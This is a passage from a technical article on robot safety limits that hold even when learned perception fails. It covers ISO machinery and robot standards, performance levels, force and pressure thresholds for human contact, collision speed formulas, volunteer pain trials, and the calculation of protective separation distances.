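# Safety limits that hold even when a learned system misperceives the world

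## What it means for a safety limit not to depend on perception

A perception-independent safety limit restricts what a machine can do so that people are protected even when the machine misidentifies, mislocates or fails to detect the things around it. Familiar examples from industry are speed caps, weak motors and mechanical stops. The idea also applies to machines that act on the output of a neural network, because the network can be wrong without giving any sign of it.

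Suppose a robot arm moves parts between two trays on a bench, and a worker sometimes reaches into the same space. The factory can protect the worker's hand with a camera above the bench and software that recognises the hand and stops the arm before it reaches it. The arm can then run fast whenever the bench is clear, but the software has to be right every time. If it misses a hand in a glove the colour of the bench, the arm hits the hand at full speed. Alternatively, the factory can build the arm with motors too weak and links too light to injure a hand. This arm would also hit the gloved hand, but would not injure it. It is also slow all the time, even when nobody is near.

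### The formal condition

Let *w* stand for the state of the world: where the hand is, what lies behind it, what the gripper holds. Let *a* be an action and *h*(*a*, *w*) the harm that follows from taking it in that state. The designer chooses a maximum harm *H* (for contact with a robot, a force or pressure based on pain thresholds) and a set *W* of world states that the protection must cover. A limit is then a set *L* of permitted actions, and it is perception-independent if

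*h*(*a*, *w*) < *H* for every *a* in *L* and every *w* in *W*.

This condition does not involve the machine's *world model*, its internal picture of its surroundings and of what its actions will cause. The bound is the same whether that model is accurate, out of date or nonsense.

Let *L*(*W*) be the largest set of actions that meets the condition. A camera reading narrows *W* to a smaller set *C*, the states compatible with that reading, and the controller can then use *L*(*C*). This set is at least as large as *L*(*W*), because its actions need to be harmless in fewer states. If the reading is "no hand", for example, full speed becomes available. But the guarantee then also requires the true state to be in *C* whenever the arm moves, and the hidden glove violates this requirement.

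A perception-independent limit drops the condition on *C* but keeps the condition on *W*, that the real world is among the states the designer considered. For example, a push that moves a free hand aside can crush a hand trapped against a fixture. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, an article from a machine-safety firm, explains that the standards separate these two kinds of contact, and that pressure limits matter most where a tool or workpiece has sharp edges. The scope of ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements*, the industrial-robot standard of February 2025, partly describes *W*, since it assumes that the people near the robot are working adults and excludes the public and dangerous loads such as molten metal or acid. ISO also avoids the term "collaborative robot" there, because only a complete application, with its gripper, workpiece and task, can qualify as collaborative;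 an otherwise harmless arm may be dangerous with a blade in its gripper.

Designers settle most of this before the machine runs. ISO's *Safety of machinery — General principles for design* (2025), a draft revision of the basic machinery standard ISO 12100, calls this step determining the limits of the machinery. It covers who will use the machine, how they might foreseeably misuse it, how far it moves and how long its parts last. It excludes misuse that is illegal or not readily predictable. Adding states to *W* strengthens the guarantee but shrinks the set of permitted actions. If a designer includes cases involving an eye and a scalpel, the only permitted action may be to stand still.

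### Four grades of dependence

We can sort protections into four grades by how much they have to measure: physical construction, internal sensing, simple presence detection and learned perception.

Limits built into a machine's physical construction need no measurement. ISO lists two such measures in the draft. One is to keep the actuating force too low for the moving part to create a hazard, and the other is to limit the part's mass or speed, and hence its kinetic energy. Slowing a 4-kilogram arm from 2 metres per second to 0.25 metres per second cuts its kinetic energy from 8 joules to an eighth of a joule. Rounded edges and clutches that slip above a set torque also belong in this grade. The 2025 robot standard has a separate Class I for very weak arms, with a prescribed test of the maximum force that the arm can exert.

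Many arms are strong enough to hurt someone and stay slow only because a controller limits their speed. The controller uses internal sensing. It measures joint angle, speed, torque or motor current, and intervenes when a value passes its threshold. It doesn't use the position of the hand, so the limit is still perception-independent, but *W* now has to include working sensors and correct settings. Suppose a joint turns at 0.5 radians per second and the tip of the tool is 0.5 metres away, so the tip moves at 0.25 metres per second. If a technician fits a gripper 0.2 metres longer and leaves the old length in the settings, the tip moves at 0.35 metres per second while the controller still computes 0.25.

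A light curtain is a row of beams across the opening of a robot cell. It detects only whether something opaque has interrupted the light, so a hand, a sleeve and a cardboard box all have the same effect. Strictly speaking, the limit still depends on perception, since "blocked" and "clear" lead to different permitted actions. But the curtain has to get only one physical fact right, and an engineer can write down and inspect the other assumptions: every route to the arm crosses the beams, nobody is already inside, and the arm can stop before the hand reaches it.

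The camera over the bench belongs to the last grade because a learned system has to pick out a hand, in any glove and any light, from an array of pixels. This can be hard. *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human–Robot Collaboration* (2026) tested three general-purpose vision-language models, which take in images and text, as collision monitors. One task was to classify whether a robot was safely clear, about to collide or already in contact, and the other was to warn before contact. The best result on either task was a Macro-F1 of 56%, a score that weights each class equally and would be 100% with no errors. Depth images did not reliably help. A detector trained for one workplace may well do better, but it would still belong to the last grade.

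### Designing the hazard out comes first

Machinery engineers rank protections in a fixed order. ISO puts inherently safe design first, which means changing the machine itself to remove a hazard or reduce its risk. Guards and protective devices come second, for whatever the design cannot practicably remove, and warnings and instructions come third. The essential requirements of the EU's Machinery Directive set the same order, according to IFA (2017), the occupational-safety institute of the German Social Accident Insurance.

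The argument for this order rests on experience. Measures built into the machine tend to stay effective, whereas ISO notes that "even well-designed safeguarding can fail or be defeated" and that people may not follow instructions. ISO lists slowed production among the reasons people are tempted to defeat a safeguard. If a camera system stops the arm whenever someone's sleeve passes by, workers have a reason to disable it. They can't remove the limit set by a small motor without replacing the motor.

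The order of preference does not exactly match the four grades. A software speed cap is perception-independent, but ISO classes a device that keeps a machine within a speed limit as a protective device, which belongs to the second step. The arm can still cause harm, and the cap protects people only while the control system works. The first step is not always enough, because an arm weak enough to be harmless may be too weak for the job. Most machines therefore rely on some control system, and the designer has to know how often that system will fail.

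### How engineers grade a control system

*Functional safety* is the part of safety that depends on control systems and other protective measures working correctly. Its basic unit is the *safety function*, such as a speed limit or a protective stop, whose failure can immediately raise the risk of harm. ISO 13849-1 (ISO, 2023), the standard for safety-related control systems, grades safety functions into five *performance levels*, from a to e, by how often they fail dangerously. A failure is dangerous if it leaves the protection unable to act when needed, so a fault that only stops the arm does not count. *PL (Performance Level)*, a guide by the sensor maker Keyence, reproduces the failure-rate band for each level from the 2006 edition. The last column below converts these bands into average times between dangerous failures for a machine that runs continuously.

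| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between them |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 to 11 years |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 38 years |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 to 114 years |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |

Engineers estimate the failure rate for level d from a system's parts rather than by watching a robot for a thousand years. They use the mean time to dangerous failure of each component, the share of faults that built-in diagnostics catch, the way the channels connect, and the chance that one cause disables several of them. Machine builders began relying on component failure probabilities fairly recently. IFA describes how this approach replaced an older standard, EN 954, whose requirements were purely deterministic.

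The level that a function needs depends on the risk it has to reduce. The earlier robot standards required level d for almost every function. The 2025 editions assign each function a default level. IBF Solutions lists level c for the emergency stop and level d for the protective stop and the reduced-speed function, which holds the robot to 250 millimetres per second or less. A designer may depart from the defaults after a fuller risk assessment. Level b, which allows more frequent control failures, is usually enough for Class I arms because they are too weak to do much harm.

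*Redundancy* is the usual way to reach the higher levels. Two channels monitor the same speed, and either can stop the arm. If each has a one in a thousand chance of being out of order, and the faults are independent, the chance that both are is one in a million. But if one fault in a hundred has a shared cause that disables both channels, such as a surge on a common power supply, that chance rises to roughly one in 90,000.

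A stop must also leave the machine in a safe state. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), the Indian edition of the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, defines a safety function as one intended to reach or maintain a *safe state* with respect to a particular hazardous event. For a bench-mounted arm, the safe state is usually standing still without drive power, with brakes holding the joints and the gripper still holding its load. In the notation above, the action "stop" must be harmless in every state in *W*, because otherwise a fault that triggers the stop could cause an injury.

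### Why a neural network does not fit the scale

Performance levels work best for parts that wear out or break at random. A relay welds shut after an unpredictable number of operations, but a large batch of relays yields a stable average. A network that looks for hands in pictures mostly has *systematic failures*, which the Bureau of Indian Standards defines as failures tied deterministically to a cause that only a change to the design, the manufacturing process or something comparable can remove. If a glove makes the network miss a hand today, it will do the same tomorrow, and for every copy of the network in every factory. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) argues on these grounds that hardware reliability methods do not carry over, because measuring software through random failures is technically infeasible and draws attention away from the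 design faults that cause the failures.

Treating the inputs to such a network as random makes it possible to assign the network a failure probability. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) does this for an emergency braking system with an image detector. The detector is deterministic and has no memory of earlier images, but if images are drawn at random from the input space, each miss behaves like a random fault with a constant probability. The system confirms a detection when enough images in a group agree, so the binomial formula gives the chance that it overlooks an object.

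Such a calculation depends heavily on the assumption that failures are independent. Suppose a network misses the hand in one test picture out of a hundred, and the arm stops if any of three successive frames shows a hand. If the misses are independent, the network misses the hand in all three frames once in a million times. But three frames taken within a tenth of a second show the same glove in the same light, and a network without memory will give nearly the same answer to each. In the worst case, the chance of missing the hand in all three is still one in a hundred. A second network trained on the same pictures helps less than a second relay would, because gaps in those pictures can cause both networks to fail together.

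Testing the whole system for long enough to skip the calculation is not realistic either. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 10⁻⁶ per hour, the upper limit of level d, would take about three million hours without a dangerous failure, or a thousand robots running day and night for four months. The result would then hold only for conditions like those in the trial, and new lighting or a new brand of glove can change those conditions without anyone noticing. The Bureau of Indian Standards likewise cautions that statistical evaluation in general gives a confidence interval rather than a hard upper bound, and assumes that the test data resemble the data in use.

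Ordinary software also fails systematically, but engineers regularly certify it, mainly by controlling how people write it. A specification defines what the program must do, each requirement corresponds to identifiable code, and tests follow the structure of both. In a trained network, the training data replace the specification, and no identifiable part of the network corresponds to "recognise gloved hands". Adding training pictures to fix one weakness can disturb how the network handles another. A technical report from the Bureau of Indian Standards sorts AI technology into three classes by how well safety methods can cope with it, and places deep-learning models in the second or third. Extra methods can supplement the existing standards for the second class, but no known methods reduce the risk enough for the third. In *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, a commentary on the same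 report, Ladkin (2024) says that how to verify machine-learning subsystems in safety-critical use is an open question. Formal rules on learned safety components are still developing, and one part of the planned follow-on specification, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, was at the committee-draft stage in April 2026.

The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) warns against using a network's unadjusted output scores to detect its failures, because a network can give a wrong answer with high confidence.

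### Learned controllers and the layers around them

The same difficulties arise when the network both interprets the picture and chooses the movement. A *learned policy* is a controller, usually a neural network, trained on data to turn observations into actions. It often has no separate hand detector that an engineer could test on its own, so protection tends to come from components around it.

A *runtime monitor* is a separate component that checks the system while it runs and intervenes if the system violates a specified condition. Its inputs determine how much it depends on perception. A monitor that checks joint speed relies on internal sensors, while one that checks camera images relies on perception, just as the policy does.

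A *safety filter* is a runtime monitor that replaces a proposed action with the nearest action that satisfies a constraint. The filter can compute this replacement exactly even when the constraint comes from imperfect perception of the room. *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) places a filter built from perception data around a learned robot policy. On a benchmark of cluttered scenes, the rate of collision avoidance rose from 23.1% to 91.2%, which still leaves a collision in roughly one trial in eleven.

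An *action-space limit* restricts which actions a system can take, or how much of an action it can take. When the limit is fixed in advance and harmless across *W*, it is the set *L* of the formal condition, and the bound holds regardless of the policy's quality. That quality still matters a good deal to how well the system does its work. The Bureau of Indian Standards calls such an arrangement a "safety cage" and cautions that simple output limits can inhibit a learned component so much that its behaviour mimics the limiter, which removes the reason for using a learned component.

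## The force and speed limits for robots that may touch people

The most detailed industrial limits that don't depend on perception are for unfenced robot arms that share a workspace with people. In *power and force limiting*, one of ISO's operating modes for this work, the arm may touch a person as long as the force and pressure stay below thresholds for the part of the body it touches. These thresholds serve as the maximum harm *H* in the formal condition. Engineers use them to calculate a speed limit, which depends on how heavy the arm is, how stiff the tissue is and whether the body part can move away.

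### From a technical specification to the 2025 standard

The limits began with the German Social Accident Insurance (DGUV), whose institute IFA searched the literature for injuries from external loads and compiled reference values in a 2009 recommendation, according to DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements*. ISO issued a fuller set in 2016 as ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification (TS), which is voluntary and ranks below a standard. Roberta Nelson Shea of the robot maker Universal Robots, who chaired the committee behind it, told a conference that year that the specification was "not quite ready for primetime", according to Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification* (2016).

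The 2025 revision of the robot standard, ISO 10218, absorbed most of the specification. In Part 2, ISO (2025) puts the contact limits in Annex M. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, report that these limits are unchanged from 2016. Annex M is informative, so it offers guidance, but anyone who claims to follow the standard has to apply the annex on separation distances, which is normative. Nelson Shea (2025), in *Warning! Explicit Content*, expects ISO to withdraw the 2011 edition around spring 2027.

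The same arm moving at the same speed may meet the contact limits with a padded gripper but exceed them with a bare metal one, which also supports ISO's choice to call applications, rather than robots, collaborative.

### Where the thresholds come from

Each body region has a limit for pressure and a limit for force, and the two are based on different evidence. To set the pressure limits, researchers at the University of Mainz tested 100 healthy adults at 29 points on the body. They slowly pressed a small metal plunger with rounded edges against each point until the person felt pressure turn into pain. According to DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), a guide for manufacturers and factories, the limit for each point is the third quartile of the results. Three out of four participants had reached their pain threshold at that pressure, so a contact at the limit would hurt most people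 slightly.

The forces come from IFA's review of 180 publications, and IFA aimed to stay below level 1 of the Abbreviated Injury Scale, the grade for minor injuries. Both sets of values are for *quasi-static* contact, in which the robot keeps pressing on a trapped body part. In *transient* contact, the body part can recoil and the load lasts less than half a second. Tissue tolerates a brief load better than a sustained one, so ISO doubles the limits for transient contact, except for the skull, forehead and face.

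The table gives DGUV's values for ten of the twelve body regions. The last column is the stiffness of the spring that stands in for the tissue in tests.

| Body region | Sustained force (N) | Sustained pressure (N/cm²) | Factor for brief impact | Stiffness (N/mm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skull and forehead | 130 | 110–130 | none | 150 |
| Face | 65 | 110 | none | 75 |
| Neck | 150 | 140–210 | 2 | 50 |
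| Chest | 140 | 120–170 | 2 | 25 |
| Abdomen | 110 | 140 | 2 | 10 |
| Upper arm and elbow | 150 | 190–220 | 2 | 30 |
| Lower arm and wrist | 160 | 180–190 | 2 | 40 |
| Hand and fingers | 140 | 190–300 | 2 | 75 |
| Thigh and knee | 220 | 220–250 | 2 | 50 |
| Lower leg | 130 | 210–220 | 2 | 60 |

A contact has to stay within both the force limit and the pressure limit. An edge or corner concentrates the load, so it reaches the pressure limit first. A broad padded surface keeps the pressure low, but the force behind it can still damage deeper tissue or knock the person over. On the face, a contact with an area of about 0.6 square centimetres reaches both limits at the same time.

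DGUV says the workplace layout should prevent contact with the head, and must always prevent contact with the eyes and larynx. The face limit applies to contact that the layout fails to prevent, for example when a worker leans in to look at a jammed part. It is the lowest force in the table, so an arm that might touch any part of the body, and cannot detect which, has to stay within that limit everywhere.

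### From a force to a speed

The formula in ISO/TS 15066 treats a collision as two masses with a spring between them, and Zanella and colleagues set out the steps. The robot's *effective mass*, *m*ᵣ, is the mass it presents at the point and in the direction of impact, and *m*ₕ is the body part's effective mass. The spring represents the tissue and has stiffness *k*. The robot arrives at speed *v*, and the body part is at rest.

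1. On contact the robot slows down and the body part speeds up, until both move at a common speed *u*. At that moment the spring is at its shortest and the force is at its peak. Momentum is conserved, so *m*ᵣ*v* = (*m*ᵣ + *m*ₕ)*u*.
2. The kinetic energy has fallen from ½*m*ᵣ*v*² to ½(*m*ᵣ + *m*ₕ)*u*². Substituting for *u* gives a loss of ½μ*v*², where μ = *m*ᵣ*m*ₕ / (*m*ᵣ + *m*ₕ) is the reduced mass of the pair.
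3. If friction takes none of this energy, all of it is in the spring. A spring under force *F* stores *F*² / 2*k*.
4. Setting ½μ*v*² equal to *F*² / 2*k* gives a peak force of *F* = *v*√(*k*μ). The highest permitted speed is therefore *v*ₘₐₓ = *F*ₘₐₓ / √(*k*μ).

ISO's derivation assumes that the two masses do not bounce apart. Zanella and colleagues point out that the assumption is unnecessary, because the force peaks before any rebound begins.

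The numerical example uses the Franka Emika Panda, a light seven-jointed arm with an effective mass of 5.545 kilograms when it carries no gripper. For a blow to the face, the force limit is 65 newtons and the stiffness is 75 newtons per millimetre, or 75,000 newtons per metre. The head has an effective mass of 4.4 kilograms, so μ is 2.45 kilograms and √(*k*μ) is about 429. Dividing 65 by 429 gives a speed limit of 0.15 metres per second. At that speed the arm takes more than six seconds to cross a bench one metre wide.

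A head against a wall cannot recoil, so the formula uses an infinite mass for it. The reduced mass μ then equals the robot's full 5.545 kilograms, and the speed limit falls to 0.10 metres per second. At the speed limit, whether or not the head can recoil, the tissue compresses by less than a millimetre and stores about 0.028 joules. Engineers can also write the bound as a limit on energy, which is the form some filters around learned controllers use.

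The same arm may move much faster, at 1.4 metres per second, when the body part it might hit is a hand. A hand has an effective mass of only 0.6 kilograms, so a light push moves it aside, and the doubled limit for a brief impact is 280 newtons.

The formula also explains why the arm has to be slow before it touches anyone. In the face example, the force peaks about 9 milliseconds after first contact, so the arm would have to detect the contact and brake within that time to reduce the peak. Contact detection is more useful after the peak, when it keeps the motors from continuing to push against a trapped body part.

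The calculation rests on two assumptions that can fail even when the arm works correctly. One is that the person is stationary, so that *v*, the relative speed of the two bodies, equals the arm's speed. If somebody's head moves towards the arm at 0.5 metres per second while the arm approaches at its permitted 0.15, the formula gives a peak force of about 280 newtons, more than four times the limit for the face. Most of that force comes from the person's movement, and slowing the arm would barely reduce it. The limit covers only the robot's contribution to a collision, so the set *W* of world states has to exclude people who run into the arm.

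The other assumption is about the effective mass, which ISO/TS 15066 approximates as the payload plus half the mass of the moving parts. A payload of 3 kilograms would lower the Panda's clamped face limit from 0.10 to 0.08 metres per second, so a wrong payload setting makes the speed cap wrong. The true effective mass also depends on posture. An arm stretched out straight can hardly yield along its own length, so in that direction it hits like a much heavier object. Zanella and colleagues note that the approximation is usually cautious but becomes unsafe in postures where the true effective mass is higher.

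Even basic data can be hard to obtain. In *ISO/TS 15066*, Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022) studied four commercial robot arms and found reliable manufacturer figures on joint masses for only one.

### Holding the arm to the limit

A factory enforces the limits partly with padding, rounded housings and elastic grippers, which spread the load over a larger area and soften the impact. For the rest, it usually relies on the robot's controller. DGUV expects the controller to monitor the torque or force at the joints, the speed, and the position of the arm, each as a safety function at performance level d with two channels.

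All three rely on internal sensing. For example, position monitoring can keep the arm below a certain height so that it stays away from the heads of people standing at the bench. The controller needs only the arm's joint angles to do this, but the designer has to be right about where heads will be.

If a robot arm has pinned a hand against a fixture, a controller that stops the arm and locks its brakes leaves the hand trapped. DGUV therefore requires a way for a trapped person to get free, such as a switch that releases the brakes.

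Because the formula is rough, the factory also measures the force and pressure of contact. A technician fixes a device to the bench where the arm could hit or trap someone. The device contains a force sensor and a spring that imitates the stiffness of the body part, with a layer of damping material for some body parts. The technician runs the robot into the device, also measuring pressure to find where edges concentrate the load, and compares the readings with the limits. In most workplaces, the decisive measurement is the pressure on a clamped hand or forearm, because tools and workpieces have edges. If the force is too high, the technician lowers the force and speed settings. If the pressure is still too high after that, someone has to redesign the gripper.

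Only safety functions count during these tests. DGUV tells the technician to switch off every other limit on force or speed, or else to assume the highest force and speed the arm can reach. An ordinary program's gentle movements don't count, because nothing guarantees that they will continue. By the same reasoning, a learned policy's tendency to slow down near people wouldn't count either.

The results are valid only for the configuration tested. DGUV asks for new measurements after a change of program or parts, and for yearly inspections, because worn joints and brakes can change the forces.

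### Arms too weak to need a speed controller

In all these arrangements a strong arm stays gentle because its controller works. The very weak arms that ISO (2025) places in Class I, in Part 1 of the revised standard, are the exception. Ferraro, Freda and Pera (2025), in *New standards for industrial robots*, give the three conditions for the class:

- the moving parts weigh 10 kilograms or less
- the tip cannot exceed 250 millimetres per second
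- the arm cannot exert more than 50 newtons

The arm has to meet all three through its physical capabilities alone, without help from software or safety functions. An arm that can move faster but is limited to 250 millimetres per second in its settings belongs to Class II. Class I is the closest thing in the robot standards to a limit that doesn't depend on perception at all, because it holds even if the controller fails as well as perception.

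A manufacturer can reach performance level b, which is enough for these arms, with a single unmonitored channel. Ferraro and colleagues warn that this can cause trouble when a factory adds a gripper, because a protective stop that runs through the arm at level b and then the gripper at level c may count only as level b. An application that needs a higher level requires an independent safety function or better parts in the arm.

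The 50-newton condition is based on the lowest force and pressure limits. Fifty newtons is below the lowest force in the table, 65 newtons for the face. Spread over half a square centimetre, the smallest contact area in the test, it gives a pressure of 100 newtons per square centimetre, just below the lowest pressure limit of 110.

Ferraro and colleagues take the condition to mean steady clamping, though they note that the term is not clearly defined. A blow may still exceed the force limits. An arm at the upper end of the class, with 10 kilograms of moving parts and a speed of 250 millimetres per second, has an effective mass of about 5 kilograms. The collision formula gives a peak force of 105 newtons against a free head, well above the limit for the face, but only 50 newtons against a free hand. Membership of the class therefore does not guarantee that an arm stays within the limits, and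 the company that installs it still has to carry out a risk assessment.

Class I arms are also uncommon. IBF Solutions expects the vast majority of industrial robots to fall into Class II. An arm on a mobile base will usually be in Class II too, because the base's weight counts towards the 10 kilograms.

### What later trials measured

Much of the table came from existing literature when ISO published it. *From Head to Toe* (Behrens and Elkmann, 2019) marks only the sustained pressures as values from tests on volunteers. Between 2015 and 2019, the Fraunhofer IFF, a research institute in Magdeburg, set out to collect the missing volunteer data. *Human-Robot Collaboration* (Behrens and Pliske, 2019) reports three studies with groups of 10 to 40 volunteers.

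For sustained contact, the researchers used the same pressing machine as the Mainz study. For impacts, they built a pendulum weighing about 6.5 or 16.5 kilograms and let it strike slightly faster each time until the volunteer reported pain. The volunteers wore sleep masks and listened to nature sounds so that they would not tense their muscles before the blow. Doctors ruled out any test on the neck muscle as too dangerous.

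The table below compares forces for blunt contact at six of the points. The trial values are again third quartiles of the pain threshold.

| Point | Sustained, ISO (N) | Sustained, trials (N) | Brief, ISO (N) | Brief, trials (N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaw muscle | 65 | 50 | 65 | 70 |
| Breastbone | 140 | 90 | 280 | 110 |
| Abdomen | 110 | 60 | 220 | 80 |
| Lower back | 210 | 100 | 420 | 200 |
| Back of the weaker hand | 140 | 140 | 280 | 250 |
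| Shin | 130 | 150 | 260 | 270 |

The older values hold up well for the hand and shin. On the trunk they are far above the onset of pain, and for a brief blow to the abdomen they are almost three times as high. Much of this gap arises because ISO doubles the force limit at 26 of the 29 points, but at 15 of those the factor in the trials was below two, including one point where Behrens and Pliske had to estimate it. A robot arm within the limits could therefore hurt someone more than you would expect from the phrase "pain threshold". This doesn't prove that the trunk limits are dangerous, because IFA chose the forces to prevent minor injury, not pain.

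The pressure values are more troubling because they were supposed to be the verified ones. Behrens and Pliske repeated the Mainz procedure with a control group of ten people. The forces at which pain began were fairly similar in the two studies, but the pressures were much lower, especially where soft tissue covers the bone. The limit for the palm was 70 newtons per square centimetre instead of 260, and the limit for the abdomen was 40 instead of 140. Ten people is a small group, but a South Korean study from 2019 reached similar results. A real difference in sensitivity to pain should also have changed the forces about as much as the pressures. Both points suggest a problem in how Mainz measured or analysed pressure. Behrens and Pliske do not believe the Mainz values represent people's actual pain thresholds, and they recommend replacing them.

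This also affects Class I. A Class I arm may exert up to 100 newtons per square centimetre, which is below every Mainz limit but above the newer limit at 20 of the 29 points. Annex M still uses the 2016 values, but DGUV reports that the standards committees have the trial results and will take them into account in the next revision.

All of these limits also assume that a load too small to cause pain is too small to injure. Zanella and colleagues accept this as a cautious rule. Behrens and Elkmann describe a pilot study that tested it by striking volunteers on the arm and the back of the hand until a bruise or swelling appeared, with more than a week between blows. They observed that the thresholds for pain were higher than those for injury, and that visual inspection missed injuries that magnetic resonance imaging detects more reliably. If this is right, a person could suffer slight tissue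 damage without feeling pain. The pilot had groups of only 14, 4 and 3 people, so it supports doing a larger study more than it supports changing the limits.

Accident records would be a better test, but Kirschner and colleagues report a lack of injury data for contact between people and robots. Most injury data come from car crashes, dummies and corpses, which show when bones break but reveal little about bruises.

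### A trapped hand and four speed limits

Two engineers who agree on the thresholds can still arrive at very different speeds. Kirschner and colleagues trace this to the definitions in ISO/TS 15066. Page 2 defines quasi-static contact as any contact in which the body part cannot move away. Page 16 adds that the load has to last for an extended time. Many arms now reverse as soon as they detect a collision, so a hand lying against a fixture may receive a hard blow that lasts only a fraction of a second. This is quasi-static contact by the definition on page 2. By the definitions on page 16, it is neither quasi-static, because it is short, nor transient, because the hand cannot recoil. A guide from the certification company TÜV Austria suggests another reading, in which a contact of up to half a second counts as transient if the person can withdraw afterwards.

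The choice of reading matters a great deal. The table applies the formula to the Panda arm and a hand, and its last column gives the peak force the formula predicts if the hand is in fact trapped.

| Force limit applied | Hand in the formula | Permitted speed (m/s) | Peak force on a trapped hand (N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 280 N, brief | free to move | 1.39 | 896 |
| 140 N, sustained | free to move | 0.69 | 448 |
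| 280 N, brief | immovable | 0.43 | 280 |
| 140 N, sustained | immovable | 0.22 | 140 |

The most permissive interpretation of the limits allows more than six times the speed of the strictest. It treats the impact as transient and uses the standard hand mass of 0.6 kilograms. It would allow a force on a trapped hand more than three times even the doubled limit for transient contact.

Zanella and colleagues object to the second row. For sustained contact, ISO lowers the force limit but keeps the same masses in the formula, as if a trapped hand could still recoil. The method therefore underestimates the force in clamped contact, especially for the neck, hands and arms, where the effective mass is small and being trapped makes a large difference. They recommend treating the body part as immovable wherever clamping is possible.

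Measuring on site avoids much of this problem. DGUV's device is fixed to the bench, so it cannot recoil and behaves like a trapped hand. For a short blow, DGUV requires the first peak to stay below the limit for brief contact and the remaining force to stay below the limit for sustained contact. For the Panda, this corresponds to the third row, provided the arm backs off afterwards. Kirschner and colleagues consider the fourth row needlessly slow for such an arm. The errors are more likely to persist in workplaces that rely on calculation, or in a simulation that nobody has checked against a real collision.

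### Knives, hot bolts and small contact areas

Nelson Shea herself raised the best-known objection to force limits in 2016, in the talk that Control Design reported. She said that having an arm handle a knife was not an acceptable collaborative application, even if the arm was weak enough to be inherently safe, and that the knife needed proper guarding. A cut takes very little force, so the arm's weakness offers almost no protection.

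The pressure limit covers part of this problem. A flat screwdriver tip measuring 1 by 5 millimetres has an area of 0.05 square centimetres. At the back of the hand, where the lowest sustained limit is 190 newtons per square centimetre, the permitted force is therefore 9.5 newtons instead of 140. The Panda arm's speed limit for a trapped hand drops to about 1.5 centimetres per second. The arm would be of little use at that speed. The number is also doubtful, because the Mainz plunger had edges rounded to a radius of 2 millimetres and nobody measured pain with a screwdriver.

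ISO/TS 15066 gives no numerical limit for contact with sharp objects. It covers only blunt contact and tells designers to avoid sharp contact in every case. Kirschner and colleagues explain that duration and constraint matter because a sharp edge that touches a trapped hand for an instant may only graze it, but can stab it if the arm keeps pushing.

Other hazards don't depend on force. ISO's introduction to Part 2 contrasts a small harmful payload, such as a hot metal bolt, with a large harmless one, such as a box of paper tissues. A robot arm carrying the bolt could satisfy every limit in Annex M and still burn someone.

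A force cap protects people only from harm caused by force and pressure. DGUV's remedies for dangerous edges start with padding, flatter shapes and paths that turn the edge away from the worker. If a risk remains, the factory has to put a guard around the hazard, which removes some of the open access that made power and force limiting attractive.

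## Keeping a robot at a distance, and what a robot gains by seeing

A robot arm that handles a knife or a hot bolt can still work without a fence if it stops before anyone reaches it. In *speed and separation monitoring*, sensors measure how far away people are, and the robot slows or stops so that it never touches a person while it is moving. This method doesn't use pain thresholds, and even a heavy arm may run at full speed when the area is clear. The protection now depends on the sensors detecting each person in time.

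Lucci, Lacevic and colleagues, in *Combining Speed and Separation Monitoring with Power and Force Limiting*, recommend separation monitoring where people come near the robot only occasionally. If somebody works beside the arm for long periods, separation monitoring keeps it still or nearly still, so the robot gets more work done with force limiting.

### The protective distance, term by term

ISO/TS 15066 sets a *protective separation distance*, the smallest gap at which the robot can still stop before contact. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* (Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues, 2021) sets out its six terms. In the example below, a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second while the robot moves towards them at 1 metre per second. The system takes 0.1 seconds to react and the robot takes another 0.3 seconds to stop. The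 last three values below are illustrative allowances.

| Term | Calculation | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Person's travel while the robot reacts and stops | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 |
| Robot's travel before it starts to brake | 1 × 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Robot's stopping distance, with steady braking | ½ × 1 × 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Intrusion distance: how far a body part can enter the sensing field before the sensor detects it | allowance | 0.20 |
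| Error in the person's measured position | allowance | 0.08 |
| Error in the robot's measured position | allowance | 0.02 |
| **Total** | | **1.19** |

The robot therefore has to begin stopping when the person is about 1.2 metres away. The person covers more than half of that distance by continuing to walk for the whole 0.4 seconds.

A designer can fix the distance in advance from worst-case values, or the controller can recalculate it as speeds change. At half the speed, with the same brakes, the arm in the example needs only 0.79 metres, so a robot that slows down as somebody approaches can keep working for longer. Even a very slow arm needs 0.46 metres, because the person walks 0.16 metres during the reaction time and the allowances add 0.30 metres. Handing a part to a moving robot therefore requires another mode.

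The walking speed is an assumption. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* (Bricher and Müller, 2025) reports that designers who cannot measure a person's speed use 1.6 metres per second at distances above half a metre and 2 metres per second below it. Someone running at 3 metres per second would cover the whole protective distance of 1.2 metres before the arm in the example had stopped. The set *W* of world states that the protection covers therefore excludes runners.

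### Errors that extra distance can and cannot absorb

A known measurement error is easy to deal with. If a cheaper sensor can misplace a person by 13 centimetres instead of 8, the designer adds 5 centimetres to the distance. The designer allows for delay in the same way. In the example, each extra tenth of a second of reaction time adds 0.26 metres, 0.16 for the person's movement and 0.10 for the robot's.

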